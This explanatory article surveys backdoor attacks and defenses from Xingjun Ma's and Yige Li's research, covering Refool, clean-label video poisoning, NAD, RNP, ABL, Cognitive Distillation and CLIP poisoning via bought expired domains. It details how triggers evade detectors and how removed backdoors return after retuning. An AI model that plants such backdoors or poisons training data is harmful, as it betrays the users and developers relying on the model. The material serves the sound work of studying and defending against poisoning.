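# Backdoor attacks and defenses in the research of Xingjun Ma and the Fudan Vision and Learning Lab

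## What a backdoor is and who did this research

A backdoor is a hidden link that a machine learning model has learned between a feature of its input and an output that an attacker chose. The feature, called the trigger, can be a pattern in a picture, a word in a sentence or a whole topic. When the trigger is absent, a backdoored model works normally. Researchers first studied backdoors mainly in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, and later in language models and the agents built on them. Xingjun Ma, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, has co-written papers on planting, finding and removing backdoors since 2020, many of them with Yige Li.

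Suppose a company collects photographs from the web to train a classifier with ten classes, including airplane and frog. An attacker adds a few pictures of frogs, ships and dogs, each labeled "airplane" and marked with the same small black-and-white square in one corner. Training pushes the model to reproduce the labels in its data, so it learns what frogs and airplanes look like, and also that the square goes with "airplane". The square is easier to learn than real airplanes because it looks the same every time. The trained model classifies ordinary photographs correctly, but it classifies any picture with the square as an airplane. The class the attacker picked, here airplane, is called the target class.

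Let *f* be the trained model, *x* an ordinary input with correct label *y*, *T*(*x*) the same input with the trigger added, and *t* the target class. The attacker wants *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t* for nearly every *x*. Because the model still classifies clean inputs correctly, the usual check of its accuracy on held-out clean pictures does not reveal the backdoor. In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) contrast this with ordinary data poisoning, where the attacker wants to reduce the model's accuracy in general. The same check detects that loss of accuracy, so nobody deploys the model. Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a clean model and require no access to the training data.

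### How researchers measure a backdoor

Two numbers appear in almost every experiment. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, because the target label is correct for them. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. A good defense lowers the ASR while keeping clean accuracy about the same. Both numbers are necessary because a model that picked one of ten classes at random would be useless despite having an ASR of only about 10%.

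The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, and it can be very low. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) ran six attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Four of the six reached an ASR of nearly 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which is 250 pictures. Some of the stronger attacks still worked with 50 or 100 pictures. Someone cleaning a dataset by hand may therefore find most of the poisoned pictures and still leave enough to plant the backdoor.

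In the airplane example the attacker changed labels as well as pictures, so a person who looked through the "airplane" folder would find frogs in it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids this by adding the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels or captions unchanged. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target class, because a picture of a real airplane has many other features the model can use to predict "airplane", and the model may not learn the trigger. Poisoning rates for clean-label attacks can be hard to compare, since some papers count the poisoned share of the target class and others the share of the whole dataset. When Liu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class, that came to between 0.57% and 3.27% of all the training pictures, depending on the dataset.

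### What the defender has to work with

A company that downloads a model, or pays an outside firm to train one, has the model's weights but not its training data. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) assume that this company, the defender, also has a small set of trusted clean examples, called defense data. In their main experiments, this set was 5% of the clean training data. The defender can change the weights and tries to remove the backdoor without harming the model's normal performance.

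A defender who has a suspect dataset but has not yet trained a model faces a different problem. In the Anti-Backdoor Learning paper, Li and colleagues assume that this defender has full control of training but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, how many there are, or whether there are any. The defender wants a model as good as one trained on clean data. If the defender filters out too few examples, the model learns the backdoor, but filtering out too many discards good examples from a dataset that may never have been poisoned.

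Some people use a model that someone else trained and runs. They cannot repair the weights or inspect the training data, so they can only screen the inputs they send and the outputs they receive. Liu and colleagues mention an early method of this kind, STRIP, which strongly perturbs incoming inputs to detect triggers at run time. A defense built for one of these positions may be useless in another, so it matters which position an experiment assumes.

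### The standard test attacks

Papers on defenses test against a stock of known attacks, most of them by other research groups. The ones that recur in Ma's work are these:

| Attack | What it alters in the poisoned pictures | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Stamps on the same small patch each time | Changed |
| Blend | Mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture | Changed |
| Trojan | Adds a pattern that the attacker derived from an already trained model | Changed |
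| Dynamic | Adds a pattern that differs from picture to picture | Changed |
| SIG | Lays regular wave-like stripes over the picture | Unchanged |
| CL | Adds a patch, plus noise that makes the real content harder to learn from | Unchanged |
| Feature-space attacks | Target the model's internal representation of a picture instead of a fixed pattern of pixels | Varies |

Researchers test defenses against several kinds of attack because a defense may work only when the trigger is small or always in the same place, and a test against BadNets alone would not reveal that. The Neural Attention Distillation experiments used six attacks, and the Anti-Backdoor Learning experiments used ten, four of them feature-space attacks.

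### Two attacks from 2020

Ma developed backdoor attacks before he developed defenses. The most obvious signs of tampering to a person checking training data by eye are wrong labels and strange patterns. The attacks in both of Ma's 2020 attack papers left the labels correct, and one also avoided strange patterns.

Liu and colleagues' reflection backdoor, Refool, uses reflections as its trigger. Photographs taken through a window often include a faint reflection of something on the photographer's side of the glass. Refool's reflections follow physical models of how glass reflects, so some are sharp, some are out of focus, and some are doubled, as they are behind a thick pane. The reflection also varies from picture to picture, so searching for one repeated pattern won't reveal the trigger. To a reviewer, a street sign with a faint reflection across it looks like an ordinary photograph.

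The experiments covered three traffic-sign datasets, one face dataset and a twelve-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Refool's ASR ranged from 75.16% to 91.70%, and clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in every case. On the German traffic signs in GTSRB, Refool's ASR was 91.67%, compared with 78.03% for CL and 73.26% for SIG. BadNets reached only 24.12% there, even though it succeeded on every triggered picture in the later Neural Attention Distillation experiments on CIFAR-10, so Refool's margin over BadNets is probably due largely to the setup. CL and SIG are fairer comparisons because they also leave labels unchanged.

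Liu and colleagues then tried existing defenses on the GTSRB model. Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on clean data, cut the ASR of CL from 78.3% to 20% after one pass over the data and that of SIG from 73.0% to 25% after four. Refool's was still above 60% after fifteen. They also ran Neural Cleanse, a detector that finds, for each class, the smallest change that would make the model assign other pictures to it. A class that needs far less change than the rest is probably a backdoor's target. Neural Cleanse did not flag the Refool model. Even when a defender who already knew what the trigger was ran reflection-removal software on the poisoned data, the ASR fell only from 91.67% to 85.01%.

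The fine-tuning result is weaker than it looks, though, because Liu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network, at a very low learning rate. Refool was hard to see and hard to detect with Neural Cleanse, but it was not especially hard to erase. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a different network with a Refool backdoor, using standard data augmentation such as random crops and flips, the ASR fell from 95.16% to 14.38%.

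Zhao and colleagues turned to video, where clean-label attacks had barely worked. When they poisoned 30% of the target class with the existing CL attack, the attack success rate was 78.2% on CIFAR-10, 43.7% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and fewer pictures in each, and 1.1% on UCF-101, a collection of clips of 101 human actions. Higher resolution, the extra dimension of time, few examples per class and correct labels all make it harder for a model to learn the trigger, and all four apply to clean-label attacks on UCF-101.

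Their own attack replaced the arbitrary patch with a pattern fitted in advance to push even a clean model toward the target class. It also weakened the competing cues in the poisoned clips. With the same trigger size and poisoning rate, the ASR on UCF-101 rose from 1.1% to 82.2%, and over ten different target classes it ranged from 70.2% to 91.3%. The poisoned clips made up about 0.3% of the training set, and clean accuracy showed no obvious decline. The ASR dropped sharply once more than about 70% of the target class was poisoned, and at 100% it was close to zero, perhaps because the model had no clean examples left to learn the class from. The attack also makes the strong assumption that the attacker has the training data and knows the architecture of the victim's model.

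Neural Cleanse missed this backdoor too, and data augmentation still left an attack success rate of 56.3%. But spectral signatures, a method that looks for training examples whose internal representations stand out from the rest of their class, removed 28 of the 30 poisoned clips. Zhao and colleagues respond that the attack success rate still exceeds 40% with less than 1% of the data poisoned. They do not report retraining on the filtered data, so it is unknown whether the two remaining clips would have been enough for the attack to work. Although the poisoned clips were correctly labeled, their representations inside the model still stood out, and defenses that filter training data depend on such differences.

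### The researchers and the lab

Ma joined Fudan after both attack papers. The video paper lists Ma at the University of Melbourne and the first author, Shihao Zhao, at Fudan. Its corresponding authors are Ma and Fudan's Yu-Gang Jiang, so the collaboration began before Ma's move. The Refool paper, a few months later, lists Ma at Deakin University in Australia and the first author, Yunfei Liu, at Beihang University in Beijing. According to Ma's homepage, Ma earned a doctorate at Melbourne, stayed two years as a postdoctoral fellow, and then spent a year and a half as a lecturer at Deakin, with an honorary fellowship at Melbourne, before joining Fudan. Ma also appears as Daniel Ma. The Deakin e-mail address contains "daniel.ma", and the University of Melbourne's profile, *Dr Daniel Ma*, gives the address xingjun.ma.

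Both 2021 defense papers date from Ma's time at Deakin. Yige Li, then at Xidian University in China, is the first author of Neural Attention Distillation, which removes a backdoor from a trained model, and of Anti-Backdoor Learning, which trains a clean model on poisoned data. The same six people wrote both papers, with Xixiang Lyu of Xidian and Ma as corresponding authors. In 2023, the six and Jiang wrote Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which also repairs a trained model. Ma was at Fudan by then.

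Researchers at other institutions led the later work. Hanxun Huang of the University of Melbourne led the 2025 study on finding poisoned data for CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that matching images and captions get similar representations. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for backdoors in language models first released in 2024, came from Singapore Management University, with Li again as first author. Ma is listed fourth on both papers, according to the *Xingjun Ma* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography. These details don't establish who had which idea or ran which experiment. But by the usual convention in the field, the first author does most of the hands-on work, and Li was first author on four of these five papers and a co-author of the CLIP study.

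Ma belongs to the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory, which Jiang founded. The laboratory's *About Us* page describes a broad program in computer vision and machine learning: large-scale video recognition, video captioning, retrieval of video by text description, and "trustworthy machine learning", which includes backdoor research. Another member, Zuxuan Wu, has a page describing work on video understanding and generation. Backdoors are therefore a small part of the lab's work. The lab also accounts for only part of Ma's work on backdoors. Its list of papers, *论文*, includes the video attack, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and BackdoorLLM, but not Refool, Neural Attention Distillation, Anti-Backdoor Learning or the CLIP study.

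## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

The simplest way to repair a backdoored model is to fine-tune it on the defense data. This often weakens a backdoor but may not remove it, because the clean examples never contain the trigger and so training doesn't directly oppose the link between trigger and target class. In Li and colleagues' tests of Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), fine-tuning alone on 5% of the clean training data cut the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 37.36%, but the ASR stayed above 70% for Trojan and CL. NAD retrains the whole network to resemble a cleaner copy of itself. The group's later method, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), looks for the parts of the network that carry the backdoor and removes them.

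### Neural Attention Distillation

In NAD, the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the defense data. The copy is the teacher, and the original, still backdoored, is the student. The defender then trains the student on the same data to classify the pictures correctly and to respond to the same regions of each picture as the teacher does.

Most of the image classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks. Each layer has many filters, small grids of weights that scan the picture for one pattern each. A filter's output is a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records where the filter responded and how strongly. NAD merges all the channels of a layer into one grid, the attention map, by adding up the squared responses at each position:

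*A* = Σᵢ |*F*ᵢ|²

Here *F*ᵢ is the *i*-th channel. Squaring gives the strongest responses the most weight. When Li and colleagues gave backdoored models pictures with a trigger in one corner, the attention maps concentrated on that corner.

To compare the student's map *A*ₛ with the teacher's map *A*ₜ, NAD scales each to length 1 and measures the distance between them:

*d* = ‖ *A*ₜ/‖*A*ₜ‖ − *A*ₛ/‖*A*ₛ‖ ‖

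In an example with four-cell maps, the student's map is (1, 1, 1, 9), with most of its activity in the last cell, and the teacher's is (4, 4, 4, 1). Their lengths are about 9.17 and 7. Scaled to length 1, the maps are roughly (0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.98) and (0.57, 0.57, 0.57, 0.14), and the distance between them is about 1.16. The largest possible distance is about 1.41, because the cells are never negative. Doubling every number in the student's map would not change the distance, so the student's map gets closer to the teacher's only if its activity shifts to other cells.

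The experiments compared maps at three depths in the network. The total loss, averaged over the clean examples, is

loss = classification error + *β* × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃)

where *β* sets how much the match with the teacher counts. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

Merging the channels was essential. When Li and colleagues matched the raw channels instead, the attack success rate of BadNets was still 98.44%, compared with 3.81% when they matched attention maps. They argue that backdoor neurons barely respond to clean pictures, so matching channels one by one gives training little to correct, whereas a merged map passes some correction to every neuron. However, the gradient of a squared response is zero when the response is zero, so the map can only correct neurons that respond at least weakly.

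Surprisingly, the student ends up cleaner than its teacher, a fine-tuned model that is still partly backdoored. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakens the trigger's effect in the teacher, and that matching the merged maps weakens it further in the student. If training goes on too long, though, the student picks up the teacher's remaining backdoor, so they recommend stopping once accuracy on clean validation data levels off, after about five passes over the data. A teacher trained from scratch on the clean 5% has no backdoor to pass on, but its accuracy was only 61.21%, and its student's clean accuracy was 74.53%, compared with 81.17% for the standard method.

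With 5% clean data, NAD cut the average ASR over the six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while average clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. Trojan was the hardest to remove, with an ASR of 19.63% after NAD. With 1% clean data the average ASR was 35.93%, so NAD needed a fair amount of clean data in this setup. Li and colleagues also moved the BadNets trigger to the center of the image, where the real object usually is, to make it harder for attention maps to separate the trigger from the object. At full trigger strength, the ASR was 90.77% after fine-tuning and 5.83% after NAD.

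### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

If only a few filters carry the backdoor, deleting them should do less damage than retraining everything. The difficulty is finding them without the trigger. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, find them by damaging the model's normal abilities first and then watching which filters get in the way of recovery. The method has three steps:

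1. Unlearn. The defender trains the model to raise its loss on the clean defense data, changing any weight, until accuracy is no better than chance (10% for ten classes). The backdoor largely survives, because no triggered pictures are involved.
2. Recover. The defender freezes the damaged weights and gives each filter a multiplier between 0 and 1, starting at 1. Training on the same clean pictures now lowers the loss, but it can change only these multipliers, which together form the mask.
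3. Prune. The defender goes back to the original, undamaged model and deletes the filters whose multipliers fell below a threshold.

The first two steps must work at different levels of detail. If the recovery step could also adjust every weight, it would reverse the unlearning and restore the normal weights without revealing the backdoor. Instead, it uses a mask that can only turn down whole filters. Li and colleagues say that this pushes the network to reuse the backdoor filters to make up for the lost normal features, which lowers those filters' multipliers. A simpler explanation may be that the model assigns clean pictures to the target class after unlearning, so the easiest way for the mask to reduce errors is to turn down the filters that favor that class.

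Both unlearning and recovery are necessary. When Li and colleagues skipped the unlearning, BadNets' ASR stayed at 100%, because the model already classified clean pictures correctly and the mask had almost nothing to fix. When they skipped the recovery and pruned straight after unlearning, the backdoor disappeared but clean accuracy dropped to 40.5%. Of the four combinations of fine and coarse steps they tried, only fine unlearning followed by coarse recovery removed the backdoor throughout the network.

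The unlearned model also shows which class the attacker targeted, because it has lost its normal abilities and gives nearly every clean image that class's label. RNP identified the target class this way in every trial against ten attacks, whereas Neural Cleanse identified it in 65% of trials for BadNets, 15% for SIG and none for FC, a feature-space attack. These trials used only backdoored models. A clean model might also give most images the same label after unlearning, so a single dominant label is, on its own, weak evidence that a model has a backdoor.

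In *Expose Before You Defend*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) use unlearning as a shared first step for other defenses. Neural Cleanse then has to search for a trigger for only one class instead of every class, and STRIP, the input-screening method, runs on the unlearned model instead of the original. A pruning step like RNP's removes the backdoor. They also tried other ways of suppressing the model's normal abilities, such as fine-tuning on wrong labels, and found that unlearning on clean data worked best on average over ten image attacks. They extended the approach to text classifiers and tested it on six text attacks.

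### How well RNP removed backdoors

With 500 clean images (1% of CIFAR-10's training set), RNP cut the average ASR across 12 attacks from 96.34% to 5.03%. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. To remove the BadNets backdoor, RNP pruned 41 of the network's roughly 4,800 filters, which the paper calls neurons, and the ASR fell from 100% to 0.20%.

The closest competitor to RNP was Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), a 2021 method by Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang. ANP disturbs a network's neurons to increase its errors as much as possible, then prunes the most sensitive ones. Its average ASR was 14.25%, but most of its gap with RNP comes from one attack, FC, where the ASR was 74.75% after ANP and 1.80% after RNP. Over the other 11 attacks, ANP averaged 8.7% and RNP 5.3%. ANP achieved a lower ASR than RNP on Trojan, Dynamic and AWP (an attack that alters a model's weights directly).

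The result depends heavily on the pruning threshold. In the BadNets test, RNP pruned 23 filters at a threshold of 0.65 and left the ASR at 81%, while at 0.7 it pruned 41 and nearly eliminated the backdoor. At 0.8, it pruned 178 filters and clean accuracy fell to 86.92%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which was 92.8% at 0.65 and 92.22% at 0.7. Li and colleagues therefore pruned until clean accuracy had dropped by about two points.

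They also designed two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker trains the backdoored network so that its internal responses match those of a clean network. In the other, the attacker runs RNP first, finds the neurons it would prune, and retrains the model to disguise them. RNP left ASRs of 13.22% and 18.09%, compared with 24.81% and 54.01% for ANP. RNP held up fairly well, though its own designers devised these attacks.

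Li and colleagues acknowledge that RNP has trouble when the poisoning rate is 1% or less, apparently because the backdoor is then harder to separate from normal features. With only 250 poisoned images (0.5%), RNP removed BadNets, but clean accuracy dropped from 92.36% to 56.32%, and fine-tuning restored it only to 77.29%. This is a serious weakness, since many attacks work at such rates. On EfficientNet, a compact network with few redundant filters, clean accuracy fell from 76.74% to 65.62% in the BadNets test. Using more clean data can also lower clean accuracy. When the defense data grew to 10% of the training set, clean accuracy against Dynamic and CL fell from nearly 90% to below 30%, perhaps because RNP had begun to prune normal filters.

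### Why NAD's score changes from paper to paper

The average attack success rate after NAD was 7.22% in its own paper, but later papers from the same research group reported higher averages on CIFAR-10, with 20.40% in the Anti-Backdoor Learning paper and 13.65% in the RNP paper. The Anti-Backdoor Learning experiments included feature-space attacks, which NAD's original tests did not.

The RNP paper tested NAD against 12 attacks instead of the original six, on a larger network (ResNet-18 instead of a small WideResNet) and with 1% clean data instead of 5%. Five of the attacks (BadNets, Trojan, Blend, CL and SIG) appear in both papers on CIFAR-10. Over these five, NAD's average ASR was 8.0% in its own paper and 6.3% in the RNP paper, so it did slightly better in the latter despite having a fifth of the clean data. Over the seven added attacks, its average ASR was 18.9%. NAD's higher overall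 average in the RNP paper therefore comes from harder attacks, especially FC (36.07%) and LIRA (32.12%), which uses a trained, nearly invisible trigger.

The scores in both papers also overstate how well NAD would work in practice. In the original experiments, Li and colleagues set *β*, the weight on matching the teacher, separately for each attack. In the RNP paper, they tried values up to 5,000 in steps of 500 and kept the best. A real defender doesn't know which attack was used and can't measure the ASR without the trigger. The NAD paper suggests raising *β* until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level, which requires only clean data. But a poor choice of *β* can do harm, since at 50,000 the repaired network lost more than half its clean accuracy.

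### Independent tests

*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) closely repeated the NAD experiments, using the same six attacks, the same small network and 5% clean data, with all six attacks on CIFAR-10. NAD left an average ASR of 5.70%, slightly lower than in its own paper, but plain fine-tuning left 6.29%, so NAD had almost no advantage. Some of the backdoors were weaker to begin with (CL's ASR was 45.94% before any defense), which may have made them easier to fine-tune away. Xia and colleagues were promoting a successor to NAD, which gave them a reason to understate NAD's performance but no reason to overstate fine-tuning's. Their result suggests that much of NAD's original lead depended on how well the fine-tuning baseline was run.

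Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses. More than 73% of the defenses had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits, and only about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. They then ran a selection of defenses with their default settings, so that none was tuned for each attack. NAD was among the best on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but attacks on CIFAR-100 still had an average ASR of between 20.5% and 33.2% after NAD was applied, depending on the poisoning rate. NAD nearly eliminated simple triggers there but did much worse against Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger blends in with the normal features of the target class.

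On ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, NAD ruined the models' clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that some defenses would probably perform better with settings other than the defaults, and a better *β* might have helped NAD. NAD also lowered clean accuracy in models with no backdoor, which matters to a company that wants to clean every model it downloads as a precaution. On CIFAR-100 models with no backdoor, clean accuracy averaged 68.3% after NAD, compared with 82.4% after the defense that preserved accuracy best.

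In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested RNP against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data. RNP left an ASR below 5% on six of them. On the two clean-label attacks, the ASR stayed at 71.91% for SIG and 99.48% for Narcissus, which raised the average to 23.30%. ANP averaged 15.30%, although RNP had outperformed it in the RNP paper. The SIG result is surprising because the RNP paper reported an ASR of 0.43% on that attack with less clean data. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to overlap between the backdoor and the normal features of the target class. If the same filters serve both, RNP has no separate set to prune.

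### Backdoors that return

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the trigger no longer works, but the model may still contain most of what it learned about the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this by briefly training repaired models on a very small number of poisoned examples. The repaired models regained their backdoors within a few passes over the data, while models that had never had a backdoor did not acquire one from the same training.

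Zhu and colleagues applied this retuning test to RNP and added two attacks designed to evade defenses. Retuning raised the average ASR over the ten attacks from 27.22% to 52.98% for RNP and from 17.07% to 51.35% for ANP. The RNP average includes SIG and Narcissus, which RNP had never removed. Over the six attacks that RNP had seemed to remove, the average rose from 2.5% to 34.9%. BadNets had an ASR of only 1.66% after retuning, but ISSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image, rose from 0.40% to 92.50%. The study did not test NAD.

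To exploit this, an attacker would have to get poisoned examples into the repaired model's later training, for instance when its new owner adapts it to another task. Zhu and colleagues also ran an attack that needs no further training. It queries the repaired model and uses only the answers to find small changes to a picture that reactivate the backdoor. This attack succeeded on 44.84% of inputs after RNP.

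For comparison, Zhu and colleagues repaired models using the attacker's real triggered pictures with correct labels, which a defender would not normally have. The query attack succeeded against these models only 1.47% of the time, so it had mostly been exploiting the parts of the backdoor that RNP left behind. Retuning still raised the average ASR to 10.04%, and Refool's to 70.80%, so when a backdoor returns after retuning, the model may partly be relearning it. Their own method, which trains the model on artificial pictures made to resemble triggered ones, came close to that average, with an ASR of 12.48% after retuning. Its average clean accuracy was 84.18%, about six points below that of the unrepaired models.

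## Finding poisoned examples in training data

Repairing a backdoored model can leave remnants that later training revives. A defender who trains the model can instead look for the poisoned examples in the data and stop the model from learning them, but an attack may still work if the defender misses even a few dozen pictures. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) avoids this problem by finding some of the poisoned examples and using them to erase what the model learned from all of them.

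### Anti-Backdoor Learning

ABL relies on two observations. Models learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and the poisoned examples all have the same label. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the given label. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two epochs (passes over the data), while the loss on clean pictures fell slowly. The loss on poisoned pictures fell faster for stronger attacks. An attacker can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn requires more poisoned examples.

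It might seem enough to delete the examples with the lowest loss. But some poisoned examples still have a high loss early on, and many clean examples have a low loss later. When Li and colleagues picked out the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of them carried the BadNets trigger. ABL therefore changes the loss function for those 20 epochs. If ℓ is an example's ordinary loss, training minimizes

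sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

Above 0.5, this is the ordinary loss. Below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean examples stays near 0.5, but Li and colleagues report that the loss on poisoned examples falls too fast to be held there. With this change, every example in the isolated 1% was poisoned.

In the second stage, the loss is

(average ℓ on the remaining examples) − (average ℓ on the isolated examples)

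The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated examples, so the model unlearns them while it keeps learning from the rest.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures are poisoned. ABL isolates 500 of them and treats the other 4,500 as clean. A model retrained from scratch without those 500 still had an ASR of 100% for BadNets. Unlearning the 500 reduced the ASR to 3.04%, because the other 4,500 depend on the same link between trigger and target class.

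The training schedule was less direct than the two formulas suggest. After isolating the 500 pictures, Li and colleagues trained the model on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy, and unlearned the backdoor only in the last 20 epochs. The model therefore had plenty of time to learn the backdoor before unlearning removed it. They did not test whether brief retraining would restore the backdoor, as it often does in repaired models.

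Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, compared with 20.40% for NAD. Its average clean accuracy was 84.76%, slightly higher than the 83.55% of the undefended models, though part of that gain may come from data augmentation, which only the defended models received. When the training data was not poisoned, ABL reached 88.41% clean accuracy, slightly below the 89.12% of normal training.

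Li and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate while still isolating only 1% of the data. The ASRs after ABL were:

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.01% | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan | 3.16% | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blend | 8.58% | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
| Dynamic | 13.36% | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

ABL still works fairly well when half the data is poisoned, although clean accuracy is only 61% to 71%. It fails against the Blend and Dynamic attacks when 70% is poisoned, but as Li and colleagues point out, nobody should train on such a dataset. The results at a 1% poisoning rate matter more, because real attackers have good reason to poison as little as possible and RNP works less well at such low rates.

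ABL is consistently weak against Blend. At 10% poisoning, Blend's ASR after ABL was 16.23% on CIFAR-10 and 24.59% on GTSRB, compared with 4.56% and 8.10% after NAD. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is harder to isolate and unlearn because its faint overlay resembles patterns in clean photographs. They also acknowledge that an attacker might find a way to keep the loss on poisoned examples high, but left such adaptive attacks for future work.

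### Relabeling instead of unlearning

*End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) merges ABL's separate stages into one training run. The method attaches a second classifier, or head, to the early layers of the network. A backdoor is easier to learn than real objects, so this shallow head learns it quickly. After two warm-up epochs, and again after every later epoch, the method sets aside the 20% of examples whose loss in the second head fell most steeply and trains the main head on the rest.

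The main head also trains on the most suspicious 1% of examples, but with new labels. The second head's predictions on these examples reveal the target class, and the main head relabels each one with its most likely class other than the target. For example, a frog labeled "airplane" can be relabeled "frog". For most of the attacks that change labels, between 63% and 89% of the new labels were correct. For clean-label attacks, none were, because the correct label is the target class, which the method excludes. The wrong labels still break the link between the trigger and the target class, and the ASRs for CL and SIG were below 0.3%.

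On CIFAR-10 with a larger network (ResNet-34), the average ASR across nine attacks was 5.83%, compared with 8.58% when Jiang and colleagues ran the original ABL on the same network. For Blend, the ASR was 8.95%, compared with 16.85% for the original ABL. Relabeling mainly helps clean accuracy. When they unlearned the suspicious 1% instead of relabeling it, the ASR rose by only 0.99 points, but clean accuracy fell by 3.53 points. They also tested the method on time series such as heart recordings, and it reduced the average ASR to between 3% and 7% on three datasets.

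This approach requires a stronger assumption about the attacker, because setting aside 20% of the data can remove all the poisoned examples only if the poisoning rate is below 20%. If half the data were poisoned, at least three-eighths of the supposedly clean set would be too. Jiang and colleagues found that even a handful of poisoned pictures in that set noticeably raised the ASR.

ABL itself has done less well in independent tests. When Abad and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-1K for their 2025 review, it did not combine a low ASR with good clean accuracy. Of the defenses they tested, only Metasift, which screens data before training, achieved both. They also found that ABL, even though it dates from 2021, was the newest of the five defenses that other papers most often used for comparison.

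### Cognitive Distillation

ABL's signal comes from the training process, so it can't be used to check a new picture sent to a finished model. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces Cognitive Distillation, which instead finds the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. If the model recognizes a frog by its shape, that part covers much of the frog, but if it is responding to a trigger, a few pixels may be enough.

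The method fits a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. Let *x* be the picture and *x*′ the masked version. The method minimizes

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ + *α* × (size of the mask) + *β* × (roughness of the mask)

where *f* is the model's output before it picks a class, and *α* and *β* set how much the other two terms count. The first term keeps the output the same, the second shrinks the mask, and the third keeps it smooth. The replacement color is random and changes at every step. If it were always black, the black squares in a BadNets trigger would seem unnecessary. The defender then flags pictures whose masks are unusually small.

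Surprisingly, the masks were small even for triggers that cover the whole image. For eight such attacks, Huang and colleagues kept only the part of each trigger inside the mask, about 40% of the image, and trained new models on these reduced triggers. The attacks worked almost as well as with the full triggers.

They compared detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. Over 12 attacks, six network architectures and three datasets, Cognitive Distillation's average AUC on training data was 96.45%, compared with 83.61% for ABL's loss signal. This gap overstates ABL's disadvantage, because ABL only needs the examples with the very lowest losses to be poisoned. On new test images, where ABL's signal is unavailable,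 Cognitive Distillation averaged 94.90%.

Huang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks. Larger triggers evaded detection only when they were about as large as the main object, and a person could easily see triggers of that size. Very faint Blend triggers were also harder to detect, but they made the attack less effective. In another test, the attacker controlled training and added a penalty for concentrating on a few pixels. This enlarged the masks for triggers that change a picture's overall style, but it reduced the ASR to 40% or less.

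A picture can have a small mask without being poisoned. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the pictures with the smallest masks for a gender classifier disproportionately showed blond hair and heavy makeup, because the classifier had learned a shortcut from an ordinary bias in the data.

### Why poisoned CLIP data stands out

CLIP learns from image-caption pairs from the web, which are largely unchecked, like the web text used to train language models. Training moves each image's representation toward that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify an image, a user compares it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest.

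Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis showed in 2022 that poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's image-caption training pairs is enough to backdoor it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) reproduced the attack in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, using the 2.3 million pairs they could still download from the web dataset CC3M. At that rate, an attacker alters about 230 pairs, adding a small patch to each image and giving it a caption about a banana. The attack success rate was 100%. Such datasets usually store links instead of pictures, so an attacker can buy an expired web domain and replace the images there. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning a dataset this way costs about $10 for 0.01% of the data and about $10,000 for 0.1%.

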